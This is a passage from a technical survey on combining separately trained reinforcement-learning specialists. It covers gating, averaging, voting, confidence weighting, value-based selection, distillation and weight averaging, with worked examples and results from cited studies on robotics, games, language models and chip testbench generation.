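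When training covers labels A and B, the four remaining policies could together answer questions with any of the six labels. A system that used ABC for questions labelled C, ABD for those labelled D, and so on would lose no accuracy on any label. But all four policies earn the same training reward, so the reward can't be used to choose between them for the other labels.

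## Combining specialists while they act

Any group of specialists, such as the four language-model policies, needs a rule for choosing which one to follow. The chosen specialist must be competent in the current situation, and the rule usually cannot help when none of them is. Such rules combine the specialists' outputs without changing their networks, so every specialist must remain available while the system acts.

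### What good selection is worth

Suppose two specialists work in three equally likely rooms, and each episode stays in one room. Specialist 1 has mastered the first room and specialist 2 the third. Each succeeds half the time in the second room.

| Room | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Oracle selection | Gate that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
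| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The simplest rule draws one specialist at the start of each episode, with probability wᵢ for specialist i, and follows it to the end. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (2019) describes a version for Q-learning that draws one of several value estimates per episode. If Jᵢ is the expected return of specialist i, the expected return of the combination is

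J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_K J_K

This average cannot exceed the return of the best specialist. In the example it is 0.52 whatever the weights, so combining the specialists in this way does not improve the return. The rule is more useful for collecting data, because its state-visitation distribution is also a weighted average, so it includes every region that any specialist visits.

Oracle selection picks the better specialist for each room and succeeds 80% of the time. A real gate makes mistakes. If it picks the right specialist in the outer rooms with probability q, the average success rate is

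(0.70 + 1.70q) / 3

At a gate accuracy of q = 0.8, the success rate is 0.69. Each additional 10 percentage points of gate accuracy raises the success rate by 5.7 percentage points. A gate that guesses does no better than choosing a specialist at random.

A gate that chooses between the two specialists only by room cannot raise the success rate in the middle room above 0.50. A gate that also used the starting position might do better if the specialists fail from different positions, much as the two robot-arm policies missed different goals. If the failures were independent, the success rate could reach at most 0.75.

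### Averaging and multiplying action probabilities

Averaging combines the specialists at every step instead of once per episode:

π(a | s) = w₁π₁(a | s) + w₂π₂(a | s) + … + w_K π_K(a | s)

Sampling an action from this average is the same as picking a specialist at random at each step, which can disrupt a plan that takes many steps. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a reward at each end, ten steps away. One specialist always walks left and the other always walks right, so each reaches a reward in ten steps. Averaging them equally gives a random walk, which takes 100 steps on average to reach a reward. Two pendulum agents that had settled on opposite swing directions could interfere with each other in the same way.

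Averaging can also make a competent policy much worse. If one specialist gives the right action a probability of 0.90 and the other, which hasn't learned what to do here, gives it 0.05, their equal average is 0.475. In a task that needs ten such actions in a row, the competent specialist alone would succeed 35% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the average policy.

Always taking the action with the highest average probability helps only if the ignorant specialist spreads its probability roughly evenly. If it gives each of 20 actions a probability of 0.05, the right action still has by far the highest average. If there are only two actions and it gives 0.95 to the wrong one, the wrong action has the higher average, 0.525 to 0.475.

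The same distinction matters when the rule multiplies the probabilities:

π(a | s) = π₁(a | s) × π₂(a | s) × … × π_K(a | s) / Z

Z makes the results add up to one. A specialist that rates all actions equally has no effect on the product, so the right action keeps its probability of 0.90. A confidently wrong specialist can nearly rule out the right action. In the two-action case, it lowers that action's probability to 0.32.

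Multiplying two identical policies also makes the result more confident than either one. If two identical specialists choose between two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the normalized product gives 0.69 and 0.31. Multiplication counts their agreement as additional evidence, even if both learned it from the same data. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (2024) requires that fusing two identical policies leave the policy unchanged, as averaging does.

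### Voting

In majority voting, each specialist casts one vote for its preferred action, and the action with the most votes wins. In rank voting, each specialist ranks the n available actions and gives n − 1 points to the best, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the worst. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) credits Wiering and van Hasselt with bringing both methods to reinforcement learning.

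Specialists may use different scales for their Q-values, so averaging can give too much weight to those with larger numbers. Voting avoids this problem. Suppose one specialist values left at 100 and right at 90, another values them at 1 and 3, and a third at 2 and 4. The average favours left, by 34.3 to 32.3, because the first specialist's large numbers dominate. A majority vote favours right by two to one. But if all three use the same scale and the estimates are accurate, voting loses useful information, because it ignores that the first specialist's values differ by 10 and the others' by only 2.

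Boltzmann rules turn Q-values into probabilities before combining them. Specialist i gives action a a probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ(s, a)/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more equal. Boltzmann addition averages these probabilities, and Boltzmann multiplication multiplies them. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so when the specialists share a temperature, the most probable action under multiplication is the one with the highest sum of Q-values. Averaging the Q-values selects the same action, so multiplication has the same problem of scale.

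Specialists rarely choose exactly the same value for a continuous action, such as the torque on a joint, so voting needs an extra step. The survey *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes binning, which divides the range of actions into intervals and has the specialists vote for an interval.

A vote works well when most voters are informed and make different mistakes. When specialists have different gaps in their training, most of them are often uninformed about the situation at hand. If only one of five has trained in a room and the others happen to agree on a wrong action, the competent one is outvoted four to one. Tests on Atari don't usually create this situation. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025), for example, compares voting and Boltzmann rules with the best single agent on 13 games, chosen because the original DQN converges stably on them. Agents that have all learned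 the same game are more likely to form an informed majority than specialists trained in different rooms.

Mixtures whose components train together are also a different case. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) tested them in 57 control environments with ten seeds each. The mixtures performed about as well as ordinary policies, often slightly better, with the clearest gains in the robot-arm tasks of the MetaWorld benchmark. Such a mixture gives one agent a more flexible action distribution, but its components learn from shared experience, so the results give little indication of whether separately trained specialists can fill one another's gaps.

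### Weighting specialists by their confidence

Fixed weights don't change with the situation. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021), in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed weights that depend on how strongly a policy favours some actions over others in the current state. They wanted to let game designers add a behaviour to an existing agent, the main policy π₀, by training a small sub-policy for that behaviour alone.

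Entropy measures how undecided a policy is. Divided by the logarithm of the number of actions, it runs from 0 for a policy that is certain of its action to 1 for one that rates all actions equally. (The formula printed in the paper places the divisor differently, apparently by mistake.) Let π* be the sub-policy with the lowest entropy in the current state, and H* its entropy. Entropy-weighted fusion uses

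π(a | s) = H* × π₀(a | s) + (1 − H*) × π*(a | s)

The main policy therefore keeps control unless a sub-policy has low entropy. A related rule, entropy-threshold fusion, gives π* full control if H* is below the main policy's entropy plus a set threshold.

Sestini and colleagues compared four rules in MiniWorld, a simulated room containing up to five objects. The main policy had learned to collect red boxes and the sub-policy to collect green balls, both with PPO. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, every rule improved the combined reward. Entropy weighting did best, followed by multiplication. Entropy weighting matched both an agent trained from scratch on the combined reward and one fine-tuned on it.

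The methods ranked similarly in DeepCrawl, a turn-based fighting game with 19 actions. An entropy-weighted combination of the main policy and two sub-policies, one for using a particular object and one for collecting items, won more than 70% of its fights against the main policy alone. Plain averaging failed completely in one test, where the sub-policy was supposed to stop the agent from picking up items, because the main policy had learned to pick them up and still had half the weight.

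Training a sub-policy took about 6 hours, compared with 66 hours for the main policy. In the last test, the researchers added two new features to the game, and a combination of four policies beat an agent retrained on the changed game. They expect that a retrained agent with better settings would probably win, but that this would take a lot of human time.

When the researchers added a new object, they also hid it from the main policy, which had never seen one and might have been confused by it. This step did part of the gate's work by hand. In the other tests, each policy acted in the game it had trained on, and low entropy mainly indicated that the situation was relevant to a sub-policy's goal. Confidence is a less reliable guide when a specialist is outside its training data, as the earlier example shows if the competent specialist is the main policy:

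| Rule | Ignorant specialist undecided among 20 actions | Ignorant specialist confidently wrong, two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Entropy weighting | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Each figure is the probability of the right action. Entropy weighting does worst in the last column because the wrong specialist is more confident.

### Taking the highest value under any specialist

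Value estimates offer a more direct comparison, since they predict what each specialist would earn. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a rule called generalised policy improvement. For every available action, it looks up the highest Q-value that any specialist's estimate assigns to it, and then takes the action for which this number is largest:

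π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Q̃ᵢ(s, a)

Here Q̃ᵢ is an estimate of Qᵢ, the true Q-function of specialist i. If every estimate is within e of the true value, for all states, actions and specialists, then the combined policy satisfies

Qπ(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2e/(1 − γ)

If the values are exact, e is 0 and the combined policy is at least as good as the best specialist from every state. It therefore matches or beats oracle selection, which commits to one specialist for the episode. According to Barreto and colleagues, it is strictly better than every specialist if different specialists are best in different states. The rule helps little when one agent produces a series of improving policies, because the latest dominates all earlier ones.

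When the agent compares two options, it may overestimate the value of one by e and underestimate the other by e, so it can lose up to 2e on a single choice. It may lose this amount at every step, so the error term is the discounted sum 2e + 2eγ + 2eγ² + … = 2e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be up to 0.2/0.01 = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so an error of 0.1% of the maximum return could lead to a loss of 20% of that maximum. This bound is for the worst case, and the usual loss may be much smaller.

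More importantly for specialists, e must bound the error for every state and action, including those a specialist has never tried. In the earlier two-state example, the network valued an action at 10 when its true value was 0. With e = 10 and γ = 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 200, in a problem where the best possible return is 5. Taking the maximum also favours whichever specialist overestimates the most. If each of five specialists independently has a 10% chance of seriously overrating a bad action, the chance that at least one does so is 41%.

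The Q-values must also refer to the current task. A specialist trained to find food estimates how much food it will find, which doesn't help when the agent needs water. Barreto and colleagues handle this with successor features, which predict the discounted totals of several quantities that a policy will collect. Suppose a policy's totals from some state and action are 3 units of food and 1 of water. If each unit of food is worth 1 and water is worth nothing, the Q-value is 3. If each unit of water becomes worth 2 and food nothing, the Q-value changes to 2 without any new training.

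The method assumes that the rewards differ between tasks but the environment always responds to actions in the same way. Under these conditions, it clearly outperformed the alternatives in a sequence of navigation tasks and in controlling a simulated two-joint arm.

### Following the best specialist at each step

A related rule, max-following, takes the action of the specialist whose value function Vᵢ(s) is highest in the current state. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) distinguishes it from choosing the single policy with the best average result, which ignores differences between states, and from max-aggregation, which looks one step further ahead.

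*Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how much max-following can gain. Three states lie in a row. One specialist always moves right and the other always moves left. Each move to a neighbouring state earns 1, and pushing against either end earns nothing. Each specialist can earn at most 2, by crossing the row once, so oracle selection of one specialist per episode also earns at most 2. Max-following uses the right-moving specialist at the left end and the left-moving specialist at the right end, so it moves back and forth and earns 100 in an episode of 100 steps.

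Max-following can do much worse than the best possible policy. For example, a large reward may be two steps away, and reaching it may require an action from one specialist and then an action from another. If neither specialist would earn anything on its own, both have a value of zero, so max-following instead follows a third specialist that can collect a small reward. Two max-following policies can also earn very different returns if they break ties differently.

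Small errors can do just as much harm. In one example, errors no larger than ε make max-following choose the wrong specialist at the start and earn 0 instead of H − 2 + 2ε, where H is the episode length. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the loss is about 98. The guarantee for combined policies still holds, because neither specialist could have earned more than a tiny amount alone. It only limits how far a combination can fall below its best member, so errors can still eliminate the entire gain from switching between members.

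Hussing, Kearns and colleagues designed an algorithm, MaxIteration, that estimates the values where the combined policy will need them:

1. Run every specialist from the normal starting states, and fit a function that predicts the return of each.
2. Let the specialist with the highest predicted return choose the first action.
3. From the states that this action leads to, run every specialist to the end of the episode and fit new predictions for the second step.
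4. Continue in this way to the last step, always using the combined policy so far to reach the next states.

Each specialist thus takes over in states that the combined policy has reached, much as in relay evaluation. The predictions need to be accurate only on average over those states, whereas the theorem of Barreto and colleagues assumes a bound that holds everywhere. However, MaxIteration needs access to the environment and about K × H fits for K specialists and episodes of H steps. The allowed squared error also shrinks with the fourth power of H, so doubling the episode length makes it 16 times smaller. Under these conditions, the combined policy is at least as good as the best specialist, up to a small chosen error.

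The researchers tested a simplified version, which updated its choice only after several steps, on a set of simulated robot-arm tasks called CompoSuite. They grouped 16 tasks into pairs, trained a specialist for each task on expert data, and tested the pairs on new tasks that changed one element, such as the object or the goal. For example, if one specialist can put a box in a bin and the other can push a plate, the new task might be to push the box. Each result is an average over five seeds.

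MaxIteration did at least as well as the better specialist in every case. It also improved returns more than fine-tuning that specialist with the same number of episodes, although fine-tuning would eventually overtake it with much more data. The combination sometimes completed a task that neither specialist could, but in other cases it earned more reward and still failed the task.

MAPS, the algorithm from *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, achieved no useful return on these tasks even after some tuning. Its developers had suggested that poor value estimates early in training limit its performance when the specialists are very good.

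### A gate for 60 specialists

*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on specialists with deliberately narrow training. The task is to find a controller that is guaranteed to prevent collisions among n aeroplanes waiting to land, with k altitude levels available. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components, so the program explores only some of them. At each step, a policy chooses an unexplored transition to examine and receives a reward of −1, so it learns to find a valid controller in as few steps as possible.

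The researchers trained ten policies with different random seeds in each of six settings, with two or three aeroplanes and one to three altitude levels. This produced 60 specialists, each trained for 1,000 episodes. The test had 225 instances, one for every combination of n and k from 1 to 15. An instance counted as solved if the program found a valid controller within 10,000 steps.

Each specialist solved most instances only in a narrow band around its training setting, and its success rate fell sharply outside that band. The bands differed between specialists, which is necessary for a gate to be useful.

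The gate combines a record of past performance with the specialist's confidence at the start of the episode. For each specialist, the researchers recorded the settings (nⱼ, kⱼ) of the instances it solved in earlier evaluations and the number of steps Lⱼ it took. For a new setting (n, k), each record gets a weight that falls with distance:

mⱼ = exp(−½ [((nⱼ − n)/σₙ)² + ((kⱼ − k)/σₖ)²])

The constants σₙ and σₖ control how quickly it falls. The weighted average of the recorded steps is the expected cost Sᵢ of specialist i. The gate reverses the sign, so that fewer steps score higher, and standardises the result by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives the prior strength aᵢ, which enters the specialist's total score:

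ℓᵢ = aᵢ − βHᵢ + cMᵢ

Hᵢ is the entropy of the specialist's action probabilities in the first state, and Mᵢ is the gap between its two highest probabilities. Both constants, β and c, were 1, and the gate computed the probabilities at a temperature of 2. The weights are

gᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ) / (e^(ℓ₁) + e^(ℓ₂) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

The weights stay fixed for the whole episode. At each step, the system uses them to average the specialists' action probabilities, then takes the most probable action.

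Suppose specialist X has an expected cost of 400 steps and specialist Y one of 900. Standardising two unequal numbers always gives +1 and −1, if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of specialists. If X has an entropy of 0.5 and a gap of 0.6, and Y has 1.5 and 0.2, their scores are 1.1 and −2.3, and X gets 97% of the weight. If the entropies and gaps are swapped, so that Y is the more confident, X still gets 65%. With two specialists, however, expected costs of 400 and 401 would give the same weights, because standardising removes the size of the difference.

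The record also contains only solved instances, so a specialist that solved one nearby instance in 100 steps and failed on 19 others would have a lower expected step count than one that solved all 20 in an average of 2,000 steps. The gate would favor the unreliable specialist unless the confidence terms outweighed its record. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 steps would avoid this.

### Results for one to six specialists

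Ubukata and colleagues charted the number of instances solved by mixtures of one to six specialists, called T1 to T6, and by individual specialists. Every mixture outperformed the individual specialists. They report that the largest gain came from adding the second specialist and that performance levelled off after two or three. The gate most often relied first on policies trained with three aeroplanes and one or two altitude levels, and the policy added next was usually one trained with three levels. This order supports their view that performance depends on how well the specialists complement one another rather than how many there are.

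With only one specialist there is nothing to average, so any advantage of T1 must come from choosing a good specialist. Larger mixtures add both specialists and averaging, so the two effects are hard to separate. The algorithm has a hard mode, in which the highest-weighted specialist controls the entire episode, but the study reports no comparison of hard and soft selection with the same specialists. It is therefore plausible but untested that soft selection is safer because other specialists can compensate for one that is wrong, as the study claims. The example with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 shows that averaging can also do the opposite.

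Every specialist in the mixture has to evaluate the options at every step, so the computation per step rises with the number of specialists. Total time rose more slowly because larger mixtures found a controller in fewer steps, and T6 took less than six times as long as T1. Ubukata and colleagues warn that the method may still be too slow where a system must replace its controller within a strict time limit.

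### Whether the gate had already seen the test settings

The study describes the test settings as unseen, but the grid of 225 includes all six training settings. Those six make up less than 3% of the test, so removing them would change little. The settings used in the evaluations that produced the gate's record could matter much more. They covered a "broad range", including some outside the training set, but the study does not list them.

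Each combination of n and k is a single test instance. If the earlier evaluations covered the same grid, the gate had a record of which specialists had already solved that exact instance and in how many steps. The distance formula gives such a record a weight of 1. With σₙ = 1, a record that differs by one aeroplane has a weight of 0.61, and one that differs by two has a weight of 0.14. In that case, the gate would come close to oracle selection, except where its other terms or its failure to count unsuccessful runs led to a worse choice.

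The specialists would still be solving instances outside their training, so the finding that they complement one another would stand. But we would not know whether a gate can identify the right specialist for a setting in which nobody has tested them. A clean test would leave whole regions of the grid out of the record, for example all instances with more than ten aeroplanes, and measure success only in those regions. It would also compare the mixture with whichever of the 60 specialists did best in the same record, and with a single policy trained on all six settings, which the study does not include.

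### Handing over control within an episode

Fixing the weights at the start is a disadvantage if the situation changes during the episode. Ubukata and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a gate that keeps adjusting the weights could swing back and forth between specialists.

*MPC-Net* (2019) shows that switching can work when the specialists and the gate train together. A network for a walking robot could use up to eight specialists. The gate used three for a trot. For a slow walk it used four, one for each leg as it swung forward. The gate switched specialists exactly when the feet in contact with the ground changed. The mixture learned a stable gait about as well as a single network of similar size, but violated the robot's physical constraints significantly less.

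The specialists in such a system train together, so each one practises in the states where the gate will give it control. Separately trained specialists don't get this practice. SAC agents in the humanoid relay tests succeeded in 62% of handovers. If each handover succeeded independently at that rate, three in one episode would all succeed only 24% of the time. A gate should therefore choose a specialist based on how well it can continue from the current state, including posture and speed, as well as how well it suits the room.

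If every value estimate is within e of the truth, a specialist whose estimate is more than 2e higher than that of the specialist in control is better. Switching only when the gap exceeds 2e avoids switches caused by estimation error alone, but it also misses some small improvements.

### Finding out which specialist is competent

Past results, confidence and value estimates are all imperfect evidence of a specialist's competence. Past results are reliable only in settings similar to those they came from. Confidence takes little computation, but a specialist can be confident and wrong. Value estimates can be too high in unfamiliar states, as they were in the altered games of Amidar.

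Trial runs provide direct evidence of which specialist to use. In the example with three rooms, suppose the designer runs each specialist once in each outer room and assigns the room to the one that succeeds, tossing a coin if both or neither do. This picks the right specialist 92.5% of the time and raises the average success rate to 0.76, close to the 0.80 of oracle selection. One trial each is enough because the specialists differ so much. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it would find the better specialist only 55% of the time, but a wrong choice would also lower the success rate much less. MaxIteration applies the same idea to states within an episode, but it needs many more runs.

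A learned gate could replace such trials with predictions. Stacking, for instance, trains an additional model on the specialists' outputs, but that model's own training data can also have gaps. Barzdukas and colleagues built their mixture of 20 policies from 13,506 examples, in which each of 2,251 questions appeared under all six labels, and no single policy dominated at that stage. The model's choice of which policy to follow then acted as the gate. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F provided no evidence about which policy to follow under the other three labels, and the model followed ADF there too.

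## Training one policy from several specialists

A gated system must keep every specialist running while it acts. Merging instead uses the specialists only during training, to produce a single policy that replaces them. The new policy can imitate the specialists' recorded behaviour, the specialists can score what the new policy does, or the developer can average the specialists' network weights. Imitation and scoring are forms of distillation, in which the new policy is the student and the specialists are its teachers. A merged policy has no separate gate, so its own network must determine which specialist's behaviour is appropriate in each situation.

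### Imitating recorded behaviour

The simplest method is to run each specialist in its own part of the task, record its states and actions, and train the student to make those actions probable. The loss is

L = −(average of ln π(a | s) over the recorded pairs)

This is behavioural cloning with several specialists instead of one. If two specialists act differently in the same state, the loss is lowest when the student's action probabilities equal the average of theirs, weighted by how often the state appears in each specialist's data. In the corridor where one specialist walks left and the other right, the student would learn to choose between left and right at random.

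The recordings also contain none of the student's own mistakes. If the student copies a specialist correctly at 99% of steps, it will make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-step episodes. A mistake may take it to a state the specialist never visited. The recordings don't show how to recover from there, so more mistakes become likely. Language-model researchers call this problem exposure bias.

### Keeping specialists similar enough to merge

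An early method used imitation to merge policies but stopped them from drifting apart while they trained. Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning*, divided a task's starting states into regions and trained a local policy for each. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a block from anywhere in a 30-centimetre square. The researchers sampled 10,000 starting states and sorted them into four regions with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. Training then repeated three steps:

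1. Each local policy collects episodes from its own region and learns from them, with a penalty for acting differently from the other policies.
2. After 50 or 100 rounds, depending on the task, a central policy imitates the actions of all the local policies.
3. Every local policy restarts as a copy of the central policy.

The local policies maximise

(average return) − α × Σᵢⱼ ρᵢρⱼ KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ)

Here ρᵢ is the share of episodes that start in region i, and α sets the strength of the penalty. KL(πᵢ ‖ πⱼ) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(πᵢ/πⱼ) over the actions that πᵢ takes. It is zero if the policies agree. The penalty applies in the states that each policy visits, so a local policy also learns how to act in regions where it collects no episodes.

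The comparison algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), trained one policy on all starting states with the same total amount of experience. The table shows average returns over five seeds.

| Task | TRPO | Local policies, no penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 0.5 | 16.9 | 55.3 |
| Throwing a block at a target | 23.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Catching a ball | 6.6 | 40.2 | 48.9 |
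| Walking to a goal on four legs | 23.7 | 138.8 | 146.3 |
| Climbing stairs on two legs | 564 | 1,087 | 1,138 |

Dividing the starting states and merging periodically accounted for most of the gain in catching, walking and climbing stairs, and for about half of it in throwing. The penalty mattered most in picking up the block, where local policies trained without it reached less than a third of the full method's return. On the stairs, the difference between training with and without the penalty was well within the variation between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues chose the penalty strength for each task by final reward, which may slightly favour their method.

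The central policy performed about as well as the local policies it came from. On the three robot-arm tasks it scored 55.3, 41.3 and 48.9, while an oracle that picked the right local policy for each episode scored 56.6, 41.2 and 50.2. Merging also helped the local policies learn. When they were trained without periodic merging and restarting, even picking among them with an oracle did clearly worse than the full method on three of the five tasks and about as well on the other two. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the restarts help local policies escape poor solutions.

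With the same total experience, the return for picking up a block rose from 14.7 with two regions to 55.3 with four, then fell to 51.0 with eight. Smaller regions make each local problem easier but leave each policy with less experience. The penalty also compares every pair of policies, so four policies require 6 comparisons and 75 would require 2,775.

### Launching specialists when a generalist stops improving

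Ghosh and colleagues divided the task from the start. In *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that doing so wastes the period in which a generalist learns fastest. Variations of a task often share their early steps. For example, a robot that must push chairs of different shapes first has to recognise and approach each chair.

Their example of what goes wrong later is a maze with a long corridor that leads to five possible goals. A PPO agent quickly learned to move right along the corridor, where its assigned goal made no difference. After the corridor, it still ignored the assigned goal and always went to the middle one. The researchers then made five copies of the agent and trained each on a single goal. Recordings of these specialists helped the original agent learn to use the goal information.

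The method launches specialists when the generalist's return levels off. It detects this by smoothing the return over time and finding an epoch (a round of training) whose return, plus a small margin, is at least as high as every return in the next W epochs. On Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, the generalist trained on 1,024 levels of each game. For most games, the researchers then took the 300 levels on which it scored worst and assigned four to each of 75 copies of the generalist.

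The trained specialists record demonstrations on their own levels, and the generalist records its own successful play on the rest. Generalist training then resumes with the loss

L = L_PPO − ωA × (average of π(a | s) over the demonstrations)

The first term is the ordinary PPO loss, calculated from the generalist's own new episodes. The second term rewards the generalist for giving the demonstrated actions a high probability. ω is 0.5, and A is the largest advantage in the current batch. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. For agents trained with SAC, a second network D instead estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrations, and the reward becomes βr + (1 − β) ln D(s, a).

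In both versions, the generalist keeps acting and earning reward, so it learns from its own mistakes as well as from the demonstrations. In the Procgen game BigFish, plain imitation of the same specialists raised the training score only from 24.6 to 25.3 and lowered the score on unseen levels from 24.3 to 22.1. With the combined loss, the generalist scored 31.1 in training and 30.0 on unseen levels. Jia and colleagues suspect that plain imitation did poorly because the specialists, trained without a penalty like Ghosh and colleagues', behaved inconsistently in similar states.

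The table shows average scores on 1,000 unseen levels for the seven Procgen games that were hardest for PPO, with five runs per game. The training budget includes the specialists' experience.

| Game | PPO | With specialists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 24.3 | 30.0 | 23% |
| BossFight | 8.6 | 10.4 | 21% |
| Chaser | 7.9 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Dodgeball | 12.7 | 14.1 | 11% |
| FruitBot | 29.1 | 30.5 | 5% |
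| Plunder | 9.7 | 13.1 | 35% |
| StarPilot | 38.0 | 48.7 | 28% |

With a stronger training algorithm, phasic policy gradient, the gains fell to 10% on BigFish and 5% on BossFight, the two games tested. On Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark, average success rose from 58.4% to 77.5% across 10 tasks and from 31.1% to 43.5% across 50. The result for pushing chairs was inconclusive, because the return rose only from −2,970 to −2,780 and the standard deviation over three runs was more than 2,000.

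Launching specialists while the generalist was still improving quickly, or training them from scratch, required more experience to reach the same result. Launching them somewhat after the generalist had levelled off worked about as well as launching them at that point. Waiting too long wasted experience and could make the generalist's action choices so close to deterministic that it was harder to retrain.

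### Scoring what the student does

On-policy distillation lets the student act and asks the teacher how it would have acted in the same states. If T is the teacher's policy, the loss is

L = average over the student's states of Σₐ π(a | s) ln(π(a | s) / T(a | s))

This is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, often called the reverse KL because imitation minimises the divergence in the other direction. The states come from the student's own episodes, so the student gets corrections in the situations its mistakes lead to.

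In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The student writes a response and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training then raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to

A = ln T(a | s) − ln π(a | s)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, A is 1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, A is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. The teacher provides a signal for every token, whereas reinforcement learning on language models often gives only one reward for an entire response.

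The teacher's signal is useful only if the teacher performs well in the states the student reaches. In the relay tests, humanoid agents often failed when they took over from unfamiliar postures, so they would also be unreliable teachers from those postures. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result depends on which teacher can supervise a given state, and reports that replacing a teacher can change the outcome if the new teacher's outputs differ too much from the student's.

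### Averaging network weights

Weight averaging requires no further training. If θ₁ to θ_K are the weights of K specialists with the same architecture, the merged network has the weights

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K

Averaging the specialists' weights can fail completely if they started from different random weights, even if they behave identically. Suppose a network has two hidden units. One outputs x when the input x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts the second from the first, so it returns x for every input. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are its outgoing weights. Another network could have the same two units in the opposite order, with incoming and outgoing weights of −1 and 1. Both networks return x, but each pair of corresponding weights averages to 0, so the merged network always returns 0.

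Specialists that start as copies of one network usually avoid this problem, because modest further training leaves most units in their original roles. If θ₀ is the common starting point and Δₖ is the change that specialist k learned, the average is

θ = θ₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) / K

This formula also reveals a cost. Each specialist's change shrinks to 1/K of its size, and if the others didn't learn the same change, much of its benefit may disappear. Task arithmetic adds the changes with an adjustable factor λ instead:

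θ = θ₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

A larger λ preserves more of each change but also makes conflicts between them stronger.

### The three methods on the same specialists

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They fine-tuned it on example responses from every domain, then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model into separate specialists for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The student for distillation also started from the fine-tuned model, and each training prompt went to the specialist teacher for its domain.

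The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement the merged model kept. In each domain, the common starting model scores 0% and the specialist for that domain scores 100%.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Equal weight average | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
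| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Averaging the three specialists equally kept about a third of their improvement, as expected if dividing each weight change by three also divides its benefit by three. Accuracy does not have to scale with the weight changes in this way, and the share kept ranged from 25% to 40% across domains. Task arithmetic did much better, but its results depended on the choice of λ.

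Imitation fell furthest behind on-policy distillation in software engineering. This fits the argument about the student's own states, because a model that edits files and runs programs has to continue from the results of its own mistakes. Imitation did slightly better on instruction following. Joint reinforcement learning on all three domains kept 88% on average, closer to distillation than imitation was. Most of the researchers worked at Xiaomi, which uses the distillation method in its own models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

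Ma and colleagues also found that starting the teachers and the student from the same model was critical for stable training. A teacher's probabilities are then close to the student's at first. For teachers that started from other models, the survey describes a method in which the student learns how a teacher's outputs have changed since that teacher's starting point, rather than the outputs themselves.

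### Three specialists for testing chip designs

Specialists can complement one another even when they train on the same tasks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, trained language models to write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip design to exercise as many of its parts as possible. A testbench passes if it exercises a required share of the design. (Engineers call this share coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of training data.)

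The three specialists, S0, S1 and S2, started from successive stages of the same supervised training, then underwent reinforcement learning with the same designs, rewards and number of updates. Their overall pass rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points, but they succeeded on different designs. On an image filter that needs nine valid pixels in a row, S0 passed all five trials, while S2 failed every time because it switched off the input signal between pixels, which reset the filter's counter. On another design, S2 reached full coverage in every trial, while S0 left out a required component in two of five.

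The main test ran five trials on each of 83 designs, for a total of 415. The model could revise its testbench up to three times after seeing the simulator's output. The last column shows the pass rates as numbers of trials.

| Policy | Pass rate | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialist, S0 | 85.8% | 356 |
| S2, the student's starting point | 85.5% | 355 |
| S2 after 100 more updates of reinforcement learning | 85.1% | 353 |
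| Equal weight average | 86.7% | 360 |
| DARE-TIES, worst and best version | 77.6% and 86.0% | 322 and 357 |
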